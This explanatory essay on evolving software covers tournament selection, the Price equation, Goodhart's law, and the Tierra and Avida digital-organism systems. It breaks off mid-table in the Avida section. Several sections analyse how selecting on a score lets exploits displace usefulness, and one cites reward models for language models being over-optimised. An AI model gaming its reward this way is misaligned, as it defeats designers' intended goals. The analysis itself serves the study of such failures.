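# Evolving software by designed selection, and the problem of specifying what to select for

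## How software is evolved

Evolutionary computation is a family of methods that produce computer programs, and other designs, by copying, variation and selection. A computer holds a collection of programs, copies some of them with small changes and deletes others. A trait spreads if programs that have it leave more copies than others do and the copies tend to inherit it. Over many rounds, the changes can add up to a working program that nobody wrote. The programs' *environment* is the computing system that runs them, copies them and makes them compete, including all its rules.

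Evolution does not depend on biology. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand accounts by researchers who evolve programs, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution: "replication, variation (mutation), and differential fitness (competition)". A computer meets the first by copying a data structure in memory and the second by randomly altering parts of the copy, but most of the difficulty is in meeting the third.

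The idea of evolving software is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1950) proposed programming a simple "child machine" and improving it by trial. In his parallel with evolution, the machine's structure is the hereditary material, changes to it are mutations, and the experimenter's judgment replaces natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than natural evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation to fix it. In Darwin, a game produced at Bell Labs in 1961, programs tried to stop each other from running. In Core War, a similar game from 1984, programs could win by copying themselves as fast as possible. Tierra and Avida, two systems from the early 1990s, turned such contests into scientific experiments. In the same years, John Koza popularised *genetic programming*, which breeds programs for a set task. Nearly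 all the variation in these systems was random, but language models that edit code now make changes closer to the informed mutations Turing had in mind.

### One generation on a tiny task

Suppose a designer has a table that pairs the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 with the outputs 1, 3, 7 and 13, and wants a program that computes the rule behind it. The rule is x² + x + 1, but the computer has only the table. Programs may use the input x, whole numbers, addition, subtraction and multiplication. An *evaluator* is the code that runs each program and computes its *score*. Here the evaluator adds up how far the program's four outputs are from the table's, so a lower score is better and a perfect program scores 0.

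The run begins with a population of random programs, in this case four.

| Program | Outputs for 0, 1, 2, 3 | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: x + 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 + 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 |
| B: x·x + 1 | 1, 2, 5, 10 | 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| C: 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 + 0 + 4 + 10 = 16 |
| D: x | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 + 2 + 5 + 10 = 18 |

All four are wrong, but some are less wrong than others, and selection needs only that.

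Next the computer has to choose parents. In *tournament selection* it draws a few programs at random, compares their scores, and makes the best of them a parent. With tournaments of two, there are six possible pairs. B wins all three of its pairs, A beats C and D, C beats only D, and D never wins. Changing the size of the tournament changes the odds:

| Tournament size | A becomes parent | B | C | D |
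| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If each tournament has only one program, parents are chosen at random, and if it includes the whole population, only the current best program reproduces. Sizes in between let mediocre programs reproduce occasionally, which is useful because one may contain a part that the best program lacks.

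With tournaments of two, the next generation might come about like this:

- The computer draws A and C. A wins, and the computer copies it unchanged. The child is x + 1, with error 14.
- It draws C and D. C wins, and a *mutation* replaces the constant 3 with a random new fragment, x·x. The child's outputs are 0, 1, 4 and 9, so its error is 10, down from its parent's 16.
- It draws B and D, and B wins; it draws A and D, and A wins. *Recombination* (also called crossover) cuts the constant 1 out of a copy of B and puts the whole of A in the gap. The child is x·x + (x + 1), with error 0.
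- It draws B and C. B wins, and a mutation turns its plus sign into a minus. The child is x·x − 1, with error 14, a good deal worse than its parent's 6.

In the last step, replacement, the computer deletes the four old programs and the four children become the population. The average error has fallen from 13.5 to 9.5, and one program is exactly right, having taken a square from one parent and the rest from the other. The computer would therefore stop here. If no program were right, it would score the new population and repeat the steps.

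This example uses draws chosen to keep it short. A conventional genetic-programming run maintains a population of hundreds or thousands of programs for perhaps ten to fifty generations, and it may still end with only an approximation.

### How hard to select

Tournament selection is the standard method largely because it is simple and fast, according to *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023). It also ignores the scale of the scores. In an older scheme, proportionate selection, a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, where higher is better. Two programs scoring 1 and 2 then have odds of one to two. Adding 100 points to every score changes the odds to 101 to 102, so selection barely favors the better program, even though the programs are the same. A tournament depends only on which score is better, so the added points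 make no difference.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and Deb calculated how much the selection method affects how quickly the best programs take over a population. They start from the fact that the number of programs of a given kind in the next generation is the current number plus births minus deaths. If each generation replaces the last one entirely, the deaths cancel the current number and only births count. Suppose a large population is selected by tournaments of two, without variation. A program worse than the best can become a parent only if both programs drawn are worse than the best, so if such programs make up a share q of the population, their share in the next generation is q² on average. Starting from one program among 256, the best kind grows to about 63 percent of the population in eight generations and 98 percent in ten.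 For proportionate selection with evenly spread scores, Goldberg and Deb's approximation gives roughly 1,400 generations for the same takeover.

If good programs multiply too fast, the run can stall. Once almost every program is a copy of the same ancestor, recombination has nothing new to combine, and if that ancestor was only the best of a poor first batch, the run is stuck near it. Goldberg and Deb suspect that this is why Genitor, a scheme in which good programs multiply unusually fast, needed remedies such as very large populations or several separate ones.

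Noise in the scores weakens selection. Scores often come from imperfect measurements, such as a handful of simulated trials, so a lucky program can beat a better one. In *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, Miller and Goldberg built a model that predicts the strength of selection from the tournament size and the amount of noise. Bigger tournaments strengthen selection, while noise delays the population's convergence. They tested the predictions on a deliberately easy task, evolving strings of bits to contain as many ones as possible, so the agreement they found is better evidence for the arithmetic of selection than for how selection works on hard programming problems.

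### Breeding and competing

All the methods so far rely on a designer who computes a score. Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding, in which a breeder mates the fastest or the smallest horses to serve a human aim. In their software example, an evaluator measures how far each control program makes a robot walk before the robot falls, and the computer breeds from the programs that went farthest. Most engineering uses of evolution work this way, and biologists would call it artificial selection.

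The alternative uses no score. The designer fills an environment with *digital organisms*, programs that copy themselves and can mutate, and gives them a limited supply of processor time and memory. Those that copy themselves persist and the others disappear, as in natural selection. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers typically build such systems to study evolution, with no engineering purpose. This is a problem for anyone who wants useful software, because an organism that is good at copying itself may not be good for anything else.

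An environment can favor some organisms over others even if it doesn't score them. Suppose copying takes one processor step per instruction, and the environment gives every organism the same number of steps. Organisms 60 instructions long can double their numbers every 60 steps, and those 30 instructions long can do so every 30 steps. Starting from one of each, after 300 steps there are 32 long organisms and 1,024 short ones, if memory allows. Equal shares of processor time therefore select for shortness, though the designer may have thought the rule was neutral.

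Environments with a score have rules like this too. To guard against programs that never finish, a designer will usually have the evaluator stop any program still running after a set number of steps and give it the worst possible score. This protects the computer, but it also selects for speed, and it will remove a slow program that was about to produce the right answer. Settling ties in favour of the program already in the population selects for age. Any regular link between a trait and the number of descendants is called *selection pressure*, whether or not the designer intended it. To know what an environment selects for, one therefore has to look at everything that affects which programs get copied, not just the scoring formula.

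### Fitness, score and goal

A program's fitness, its score and the designer's goal are easy to confuse. *Fitness* is how many descendants a program actually leaves relative to the others. The *score* is the number that the designer's formula assigns to the program, and it is meant to determine fitness. The *goal* is what the designer wants the program to do, whether or not the formula captures it. Much of the literature calls the score "fitness" and the code that computes it a "fitness function", but it is clearer to keep the terms separate.

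Chicken farming shows how the goal, the score and fitness can differ. The farmer wants as many eggs as possible from the whole coop. An obvious approach is to score each hen by the number of eggs she lays and breed from the best layers. But a hen's laying depends on her neighbours. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, which uses the case as a lesson for evaluating scientists, describes the top layers as also the most aggressive birds, which peck and cannibalise the rest. Breeding from them can therefore lower the coop's output. Fitness also differs from the score, because a hen with an excellent egg count leaves no chicks if she dies from pecking before the farmer breeds from her.

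The harm to the birds is well documented, but egg production does not always fall. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* describes its authors' earlier work on a former commercial line of hens. Over more than 20 years of selection, the line's egg production rose significantly, while deaths from aggression and injurious pecking among birds with untrimmed beaks rose about tenfold. The breeders had not sought this aggression, but their egg counts, even if accurate, left out the damage hens did to one another. Breeders have responded by selecting groups of hens rather than individuals, so that the score reflects the damage each hen does to her neighbours.

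The same gaps appear in the tiny task above. Program A had more than twice B's error, but each was a parent of two children because A was lucky in the draw, so fitness did not match score. A gap between score and goal appears if we add x·(x − 1)·(x − 2)·(x − 3) to the correct program. The extra term is zero at all four inputs in the table, so the new program also has a perfect score, but at x = 4 it returns 45 instead of 21. No tournament of any size can distinguish this program from the correct one, because the table has no input on which they differ.

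Anyone who wants to evolve useful software therefore has two problems. The first is building an environment that produces useful programs, with variation that sometimes improves them and selection that keeps the improvements. The second is defining "useful" in a form that the environment can apply. Progress on the first problem makes the second more pressing, because a population that searches well is also more likely to find programs like the one that returns 45.

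### Comparison with gradient descent

Most AI systems today come from a different procedure, *gradient descent*. It works on a single program with a fixed structure, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The computer calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the program's error, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it.

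Program B can be given one parameter, a, so that it computes x·x + a·x + 1, with a starting at 0. If the score is the sum of the squared errors over the table, it equals 14(1 − a)², and its slope at a = 0 is −28. Moving a against the slope by 0.02 times the slope's size brings a to 0.56, the next step brings it to about 0.81, and within ten steps it is very nearly 1. This method uses no population, and no step depends on chance. For a program with a million parameters, the calculation gives a million slopes at once, whereas an evolutionary run of the kind described here gets one number from each program it tests.

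Gradient descent only works where there is a slope to follow. Nothing lies halfway between a plus sign and a minus sign, so gradient descent as it stands cannot turn one into the other. If B had started with a minus sign in front of its 1, no value of a would have fixed it. Evolution can change a program's structure as easily as its numbers, and it can use any score that allows two programs to be compared, including the result of a game or a person's preference between two pictures.

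Gradient descent has no advantage over evolution in defining "useful", because it also works from a number that a designer chose to represent a goal. Fitting a sufficiently flexible formula to the same four rows could produce the program that returns 45 at x = 4, with zero error on the table.

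## How selection on a score changes a population

In the run above, four programs with an average error of 13.5 produced four children with an average error of 9.5. Some of that improvement came from the choice of parents, and some from changes made to the copies. In the early 1970s the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates these two effects for any population and any numerical trait. Most of the general results about selecting on a score follow from it.

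### The Price equation

*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) sets out the four steps of the derivation in full. Each program belongs to a type. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of the population, has trait value zᵢ and leaves wᵢ descendants per program. The average number of descendants per program across the population is w̄.

1. Type i contributes a share qᵢ′ = qᵢ·wᵢ/w̄ of the next generation.
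2. Its children have an average trait value of zᵢ + Δzᵢ, where Δzᵢ is whatever copying changed, for example by mutation.
3. The mean of the trait was the sum of all the qᵢ·zᵢ, and it is now the sum of all the qᵢ′·(zᵢ + Δzᵢ). Subtracting the first from the second leaves the sum of (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)·zᵢ plus the sum of qᵢ′·Δzᵢ.
4. By step 1, qᵢ′ − qᵢ equals qᵢ·(wᵢ/w̄ − 1), so the first of these sums is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, w/w̄.

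The result is the Price equation:

change in mean z = Cov(w/w̄, z) + average Δz among the children

A covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. Here it is positive if programs with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second covers everything else that makes children differ from their parents.

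In the tiny run, a child with two parents counts as half a child for each. A and B therefore had one and a half children each, C had one and D had none. Weighted by number of children, the parents' average error is 11.5, so selection accounts for a drop of 2. The four children's errors differed from their parents' by 0, −6, −10 and +8, an average of −2, so variation accounts for the other half of the total drop.

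### A score with an exploit in it

Suppose each program has a usefulness u, which the designers want, and an exploit e, the points it collects without doing anything useful (from a bug in the simulator, for example). The evaluator can measure only the sum of the two, which is the program's score. Four programs start out equally common, copying is exact, and each program leaves descendants in proportion to its score.

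| Program | Usefulness u | Exploit e | Score u + e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Multiplying each program's share by its score, and rescaling so that the shares add up to one, gives the next generation.

| Generation | A | B | C | D | Mean usefulness | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.50 | 3.75 |
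| 1 | 27% | 20% | 40% | 13% | 2.60 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 25% | 14% | 55% | 6% | 2.57 | 4.85 |
| 3 | 20% | 9% | 69% | 3% | 2.47 | 5.23 |
| 10 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 0% | 2.04 | 5.96 |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 | 6.00 |

The score rises in every generation. Usefulness rises once and then falls, and it ends below where it started.

Because copying is exact, the Price equation has only its first term. The covariance of usefulness with the score is the variance of u plus the covariance of u with e. At the start these two terms are 1.25 and −0.875, and their sum is 0.375. Dividing by the mean score of 3.75 gives the first generation's gain of 0.10. One generation later the terms are 1.04 and −1.17, so their sum is −0.13 and usefulness starts to fall.

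The sign changes because the mix of programs changes. In the first round, much of the effect of selection is to remove D, which is both useless and low-scoring, so usefulness and score tend to rise together. Once D is scarce, selection is mainly among A, B and C, and the least useful of those three has the highest score. A, the most useful program, increases its share of the population at first because its score of 4 is above the average of 3.75. Its share starts to fall when the average reaches 4.33.

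A designer who checked after one generation would have found score and usefulness both improving. Checking for longer can also mislead. If C starts as one program in a thousand and the other three share the rest equally, usefulness climbs for seven generations, to about 3.8, before C becomes common enough to pull it down towards 2. The starting mix of programs affects the early trend, but the program with the highest score eventually takes over regardless of that mix.

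### Fisher's theorem and survival of the flattest

The Price equation also applies when the trait is fitness itself. If children have exactly their parents' fitness, the second term is zero, and the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance:

change in mean fitness = Var(w)/w̄

A variance is never negative, so mean fitness cannot fall. This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the example, the scores start with a variance of 2.19 and a mean of 3.75, so the mean rises by 2.19/3.75, or 0.58, in the first generation. The theorem applies only to the score, so it does not guarantee that usefulness will improve.

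Even for fitness, the condition is strict. It fails for the hens of the previous section, because an exact copy of a good layer may lay badly among other aggressive birds. It also fails when there is a lot of mutation. Harris (2026) points out in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that in biology most mutations that affect fitness lower it, so the second term counteracts the first.

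Suppose a fast program makes 10 copies of itself, and mutation breaks 6 of them so badly that they cannot copy themselves. In a population of only fast programs, mean fitness is 10. A generation later, 60 percent of the population is broken and mean fitness is 4. It stays at 4 because in each generation selection raises it by 6 (a variance of 24 divided by a mean of 4) and mutation lowers it by 6.

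A sturdy program that makes only 6 copies, of which mutation breaks one in ten, leaves 5.4 working copies to the fast program's 4. It therefore gains about 35 percent on its rival in each generation and takes over. If mutation did a tenth of the damage to each program, the fast one would win, with 9.4 working copies to the sturdy one's 5.9. As the damage to both rises in proportion, the sturdy program overtakes the fast one when mutation breaks about 44 percent of the fast program's copies and 7 percent of the sturdy one's. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* describes such a switching point as a critical mutation rate, above which a population can no longer stay on a high, steep peak of fitness but can stay on a lower, flatter one.

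Biologists call this *survival of the flattest*. Harris gives a formula for a smooth peak of height f, on which the population's long-run growth factor is

f · (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

where d is the number of dimensions in which a program can vary and ν is the square of the typical mutation size divided by the peak's width. In two dimensions, a peak of height 10 that is only as wide as a typical mutation gives a growth factor of 3.8. A peak half as high and ten times as wide gives 4.5, so its occupants win.

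Researchers have seen the same reversal in digital organisms. They evolved 40 pairs of populations, with one population in each pair mutating at four times the rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the organisms evolved at the lower rate copied themselves more than one and a half times as fast as their counterparts. When the researchers made these 12 pairs compete at increasing mutation rates, the slower copiers won in every pair once the rate was high enough.

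*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* objects to treating "flattest" as the opposite of "fittest", because resistance to mutation is part of fitness when mutation is heavy. That seems right if fitness is counted over several generations. When people breed software, then, the mutation rate helps determine which programs win. At a high rate, an excellent program that almost any edit would break can lose to a mediocre one that tolerates edits.

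### Traits that change together

Animal and plant breeders have their own short form of this arithmetic, the *breeder's equation*:

R = h²·S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the population's, R is how far their offspring's average exceeds it, and h², the *heritability*, is the share of the trait's variance that parents pass on. Frank derives this equation from the Price equation by splitting the trait into an inherited part and a remainder that the next generation loses. Suppose a population of programs averages 50 points in noisy trials, the chosen parents average 60, and half the variance in measured scores comes from luck. If copying is exact, h² is one half and the children will average about 55. Miller and Goldberg modelled this weakening of selection by noise.

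The simple proportion relies on the inherited part having a normal (bell-shaped) distribution among the parents. Houchmandzadeh (2013) notes in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* that nobody can observe this distribution directly.

With several traits, selecting for one moves others. If both the first and second traits affect fitness, the change in the first trait is

Δz₁ = G₁₁·β₁ + G₁₂·β₂

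G₁₁ is the first trait's inherited variance, and G₁₂ is its inherited covariance with the second. Each β is the slope of relative fitness against a trait, with the other trait held fixed. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* uses the many-trait version of this formula to separate the direct response, G₁₁·β₁, from the indirect response, G₁₂·β₂. When breeders select only on the second trait, β₁ is zero, but the first trait still changes by G₁₂·β₂, which is called a *correlated response*.

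In the four-program example, both slopes equal one divided by the mean score. In the first generation, the direct response of usefulness is 1.25/3.75, or +0.33, and the indirect response, through the exploit, is −0.23. In the next generation, the direct response is +0.24 and the indirect response is −0.27.

Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019), in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, report that annual milk yield in American Holsteins rose by 79 percent between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms, while the time cows needed to conceive grew by about 30 days. Since 1964, the University of Minnesota had kept an unselected line of Holsteins under the same management as a line selected for milk. The selected line followed both national trends and the unselected line followed neither, which suggests that selection, rather than better feed or busier farms,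 caused them.

Breeders were not selecting for poor fertility. For almost the whole period, until 2003, the genetic evaluation they relied on omitted the daughters' pregnancy rate. Ma and colleagues also compared the genomes of the unselected line with those of contemporary Holsteins and estimated that selection had affected about 40 percent of the genome. In the affected regions that contain known fertility genes, variants that raise milk yield tend to lower the pregnancy rate, and this tendency is stronger there than across the genome as a whole. This supports a genetic link between milk yield and fertility but does not identify the genes responsible.

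### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general warning that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This usual wording comes from a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern on auditing British universities. It doesn't specify how bad the measure becomes or how soon, but a statistical version of the law does.

Let a program's score again be u + e, with both measured from their averages. If u and e are independent and normally distributed, then

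expected u at a given score = score × Var(u)/(Var(u) + Var(e))

This is the breeder's equation again, with usefulness in place of the inherited part. If usefulness (u) and the rest of the score (e) vary equally, a program that scores 6 above average is on average 3 above average in usefulness. If e has three times the variance of u, it is on average only 1.5 above. The top scorers are therefore less useful than their scores suggest, but average usefulness keeps rising with the score, however high the score gets.

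The result is different if e has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The table gives the average usefulness of programs that score above a cutoff. Usefulness is normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The exploit has the same distribution in the middle column. In the last column, the chance that the exploit exceeds x is 1/x³ (for x above 1), which gives it a mean of 1.5 and a variance of only 0.75.

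| Score above | Mean usefulness, normal exploit | Mean usefulness, heavy-tailed exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.15 |

With the heavy tail, the average usefulness of the selected programs rises until the cutoff reaches about 3, then falls back towards the average of all programs. Comparing variances would not predict this fall, since the heavy-tailed exploit has the smaller variance of the two. The result depends on the most likely way to get an extreme score. If both parts are normal, a total of 20 is far more likely to come from a usefulness of 10 and an exploit of 10 than from a usefulness of 0 and an exploit of 20, because each further point is harder to get than the last. With the heavy tail, an exploit above 20 has a chance of 1 in 8,000, while a usefulness of even 5 is rarer than one in a million.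 Nearly every program that scores above 20 therefore has ordinary usefulness and a huge exploit.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. Suppose u and e are independent, u has a finite mean, and e is "subexponential", which means roughly that if two independent draws of e have a very large sum, one of them almost certainly supplied nearly all of it. Suppose also that the tail of u is enough thinner than that of e that, for some p above 1, t^p × P(u > t) / P(e > t) tends to 0 as t grows. Then the average usefulness of programs scoring above t tends to the average for all programs, so in the limit selecting on the score doesn't improve average usefulness. A companion theorem shows that if the tail of e is so thin that P(e > t + 1) / P(e > t) tends to 0, and u has no upper bound, the average usefulness of the selected programs grows without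 limit.

Selecting on a score can also leave a population worse at the intended goal than no selection would. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which increasing the score further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that as this tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers drops to zero and then turns negative.

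Independence is the weak point in the reassuring half of this theory. In the four-program example nothing has a heavy tail, and usefulness falls anyway, because the program with the big exploit is not very useful. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample with normal distributions. Usefulness has variance 1, and the error has variance 4 for programs whose usefulness is between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from programs in the middle band, so their usefulness cannot keep growing. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because at very high scores the programs at the top of the band crowd out the rest, but the point survives.)

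Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, also drop the independence assumption, but they are less worried about thin tails. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the error are thin-tailed. The two results need not conflict, since a ceiling of 1 is still better than an average of 0. They also construct an example with a thin-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error in which pushing the measure too far damages the goal.

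Studies of reward models, which are programs trained to score a language model's answers, give some evidence on which problem matters more in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found that the scores of tens of thousands of texts looked mostly thin-tailed, with one ambiguous case. But Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimising hard against small reward models lowers the true quality of answers. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is dependence between error and usefulness, though they allow that a more powerful search might still find a heavy tail.

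### What the covariances leave out

The Price equation is exact for one generation, but its output is not enough to calculate the next. Frank calls this a lack of *dynamic sufficiency*. The equation gives the new mean, but calculating the next one requires the new covariance, which depends on the whole distribution of programs. The table for A, B, C and D could run to generation 10 only because it listed every program. Someone who knew only the first generation's gain of 0.10 and assumed it would continue would predict a usefulness of 3.0 after five generations, but the actual figure is 2.25.

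Critics, including the biologist Martin Nowak and the theorist Matthijs van Veelen, have gone further and dismissed the equation as a tautology that people mistake for a model. Frank agrees that it is a tautology and notes that he was probably the first to call it one. He argues that a good notation can reveal connections, and that any method would make the same predictions from the same assumptions. On either view, a designer can use the equation to account for what selection did, but needs separate knowledge of how the programs vary and what they score to forecast what it will do.

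Selection can change the covariances between traits even when no new gene variants arise. *SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures* simulated 50 generations of dairy breeding under several selection rules. In one scenario, every relevant variant either improved both milk and fertility or harmed both. The correlation between the two traits still fell from about 0.65 to 0.34, because selection changed the frequencies of variants with unequal effects on the two traits.

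New variants can change the covariances abruptly. Suppose C has taken over the population, so every program has usefulness 2 and scores 6. With no variation left, every covariance is zero. If a mutation then produces a program with usefulness 1 and exploit 7, it scores 8, takes over, and halves the population's usefulness. If the mutation instead produces a program with usefulness 7 and no exploit, it scores 7, takes over, and raises the population's usefulness from 2 to 7. The covariances measured before the mutation are zero in both cases, so they can't be used to predict which will happen.

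## Environments where programs compete for resources

A designer who gives programs no scores still has to decide how they get processor time and memory, and those rules determine much of what the environment selects for. The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, one of the first environments of this kind, to see whether self-copying programs would diversify as living things have. They did, and parasites appeared early in his runs. But the programs got better only at reproducing, and Ray's explanation for this suggests what an environment needs to produce anything useful.

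### The design of Tierra

Tierra runs its programs on an emulated computer that nobody has built. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) gives two reasons for not using a real one. On a real computer, a self-copying program that mutates could become a virus that is hard to eradicate, whereas inside an emulator it is only data. Also, almost any random change to real machine code produces a program that doesn't work.

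Ray dealt with the brittleness by designing a new language. It has 32 instructions of five bits each, so flipping a bit always produces another valid instruction. Most machine languages attach numbers to their instructions, such as the address to jump to, which makes the number of possible instructions enormous. Ray puts it at about a hundred billion for one version of the language used in Core War. Tierran instructions carry no numbers, so a program that needs one builds it inside the processor by flipping the lowest bit and shifting the bits left.

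A program without numbers cannot specify an address, so Ray borrowed a method from molecular biology, where molecules find each other by complementary shapes. Two instructions do nothing when executed and serve only as marks, 0 and 1. If the marks 0 0 0 1 follow a jump instruction, the system searches outward in both directions for the nearest 1 1 1 0 and continues from there. It gives up after a set distance, generally 200 to 400 instructions, and the failed jump counts as an error. This *addressing by template* lets code work wherever it ends up in memory. The search also continues across the boundaries between programs.

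All the organisms live in one block of memory, the "soup", which holds 60,000 instructions. An organism can write only to its own space and to one other space it requests for its offspring, but it can read and execute any organism's code.

A routine called the slicer gives each organism a turn on the processor. The length of the turn is the organism's size raised to a power that Ray chooses. If the power is zero, all turns are equal and short programs have the advantage. A power of one is neutral, and a higher power favours long programs.

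Another routine, the reaper, starts killing organisms when the soup is about 80 percent full. It removes whichever organism is at the top of a queue. Newborns join at the bottom, and an organism generally moves up a place when it causes an error, so the reaper tends to kill older organisms and those whose code causes more errors first.

Variation comes from random bit flips, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed anywhere in the soup and one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also occasionally misfire, so an instruction to add one may add two. Ray found that evolution could eventually continue without the bit flips or the misfires, because some parasites copy so sloppily that they move pieces of code from one organism to another.

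He started each run with a single organism, the ancestor, which he had written while debugging the system. The ancestor can only reproduce. It finds the marks at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a space of that size. It then calls its copy procedure, which copies the code one instruction at a time, and finally divides, giving the daughter its own processor. The ancestor is 80 instructions long, 48 of them marks. It takes 839 steps to produce its first offspring and 813 for each later one. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 organisms fill the soup and the reaper starts removing organisms.

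### Parasites and resistant hosts

The ancestor's copy procedure begins with the marks 1 1 0 0, and the ancestor ends with 1 1 1 0. A single flipped bit in instruction 42 turns the first pattern into the second. The mutant then finds the end pattern in the middle of its code, calculates its length as 45, and copies only its first 45 instructions. Its daughter has no copy procedure and cannot reproduce alone. But when the daughter calls for one, the search continues into the neighbouring code. If an intact organism lies close enough, the daughter's processor executes that organism's copy procedure and returns when the copying is done.

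Ray saw such parasites within the first few million instructions of a run, which took his laptop less than an hour. A 45-instruction parasite is little more than half as long as its host, so it reproduces faster if both get equal turns. It harms the host only by competing for space. When hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copy procedure within reach, so their calls fail and the reaper removes them. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey.

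Resistant hosts appeared that were 79 instructions long. When Ray placed one 45-instruction parasite between two of these hosts, its descendants multiplied briefly and then died out, whereas the same parasite could coexist with the ancestor indefinitely. Populations of 79-instruction hosts sometimes kept parasites out for long periods. Eventually a 51-instruction parasite overcame the resistance, although 14 other variants of the same length could not.

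In some 80-instruction organisms, the copy procedure no longer returned control to the caller. When a parasite's processor entered this procedure, it went on to run code that loaded the host's location and length, and from then on it copied the host. These "hyper-parasites" drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. Organisms of 61 instructions then evolved that could reproduce only next to their own kind, because each relied on its neighbour to pass on a jump. They saved space partly by using templates of three marks instead of the ancestor's four. Cheaters of 27 instructions later settled between them and captured the processor as it passed.

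Ray also tested how parasites affect the variety of hosts. He ran 20 host sizes together without mutation, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest were left. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 15 host sizes and the parasite remained after 35 million instructions.

Nobody designed or scored these strategies, and some are ingenious. But all of them are ways for a program to get copied with less code or by exploiting other programs.

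### Nothing to do but copy

*A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) identifies the main obstacle to complexity in Tierra. A program of twenty to sixty bytes that copies itself efficiently "can not be beat" by a much more complex one, because the complex one takes longer to copy.

When programs get equal shares of processor time, selection favors shorter ones. If a mutant of the ancestor gained 80 more instructions that sorted lists perfectly, it would reproduce half as often as the ancestor, and the environment would not reward it for sorting.

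Ray's earlier runs show that size is only part of the problem. When he made each program's turn proportional to its length, programs stayed at around 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then jumped to between 400 and 800 instructions within another one or two million steps. When he favoured length outright, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. Long programs can therefore beat short ones if the environment rewards length, but then it is selecting for length, and the long programs still had no task except to reproduce. They were also easier to damage, since at Tierra's copying error rates between 27 and 55 percent of the copies of an 800-instruction program contain at least one flipped bit. Two of Ray's populations died out soon after their dominant programs grew past 700 instructions.

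Ray's proposed remedy was to make the environment more demanding by spreading Tierra across the internet. Spare processor time would be most plentiful at night, so organisms that could detect it and move to it would have an advantage. People could then collect any useful programs that evolved. A more direct remedy is to reward organisms for doing something useful.

### Paying for computation

Avida keeps much of Tierra's design, including self-copying programs and addressing by template, but its organisms can earn processor time by performing computations. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to study how biological evolution produces features that need many parts to work together.

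The organisms could read strings of 32 bits and output a result. If the result was the correct answer for one of nine logic functions, the organism's processor sped up. Only one of the language's 26 instructions, nand, performed logic. It returned 0 if both input bits were 1, and 1 otherwise. Organisms could build each of the nine functions from one or more nands together with other instructions, and the reward doubled with each additional nand a function needed.

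| Function | Output bit is 1 when | Fewest nands | Processor time is multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NOT | A is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | A and B are both 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 (or the reverse) | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 (or the reverse) | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | A and B differ | 4 | 16 |
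| EQU | A and B are equal | 5 | 32 |

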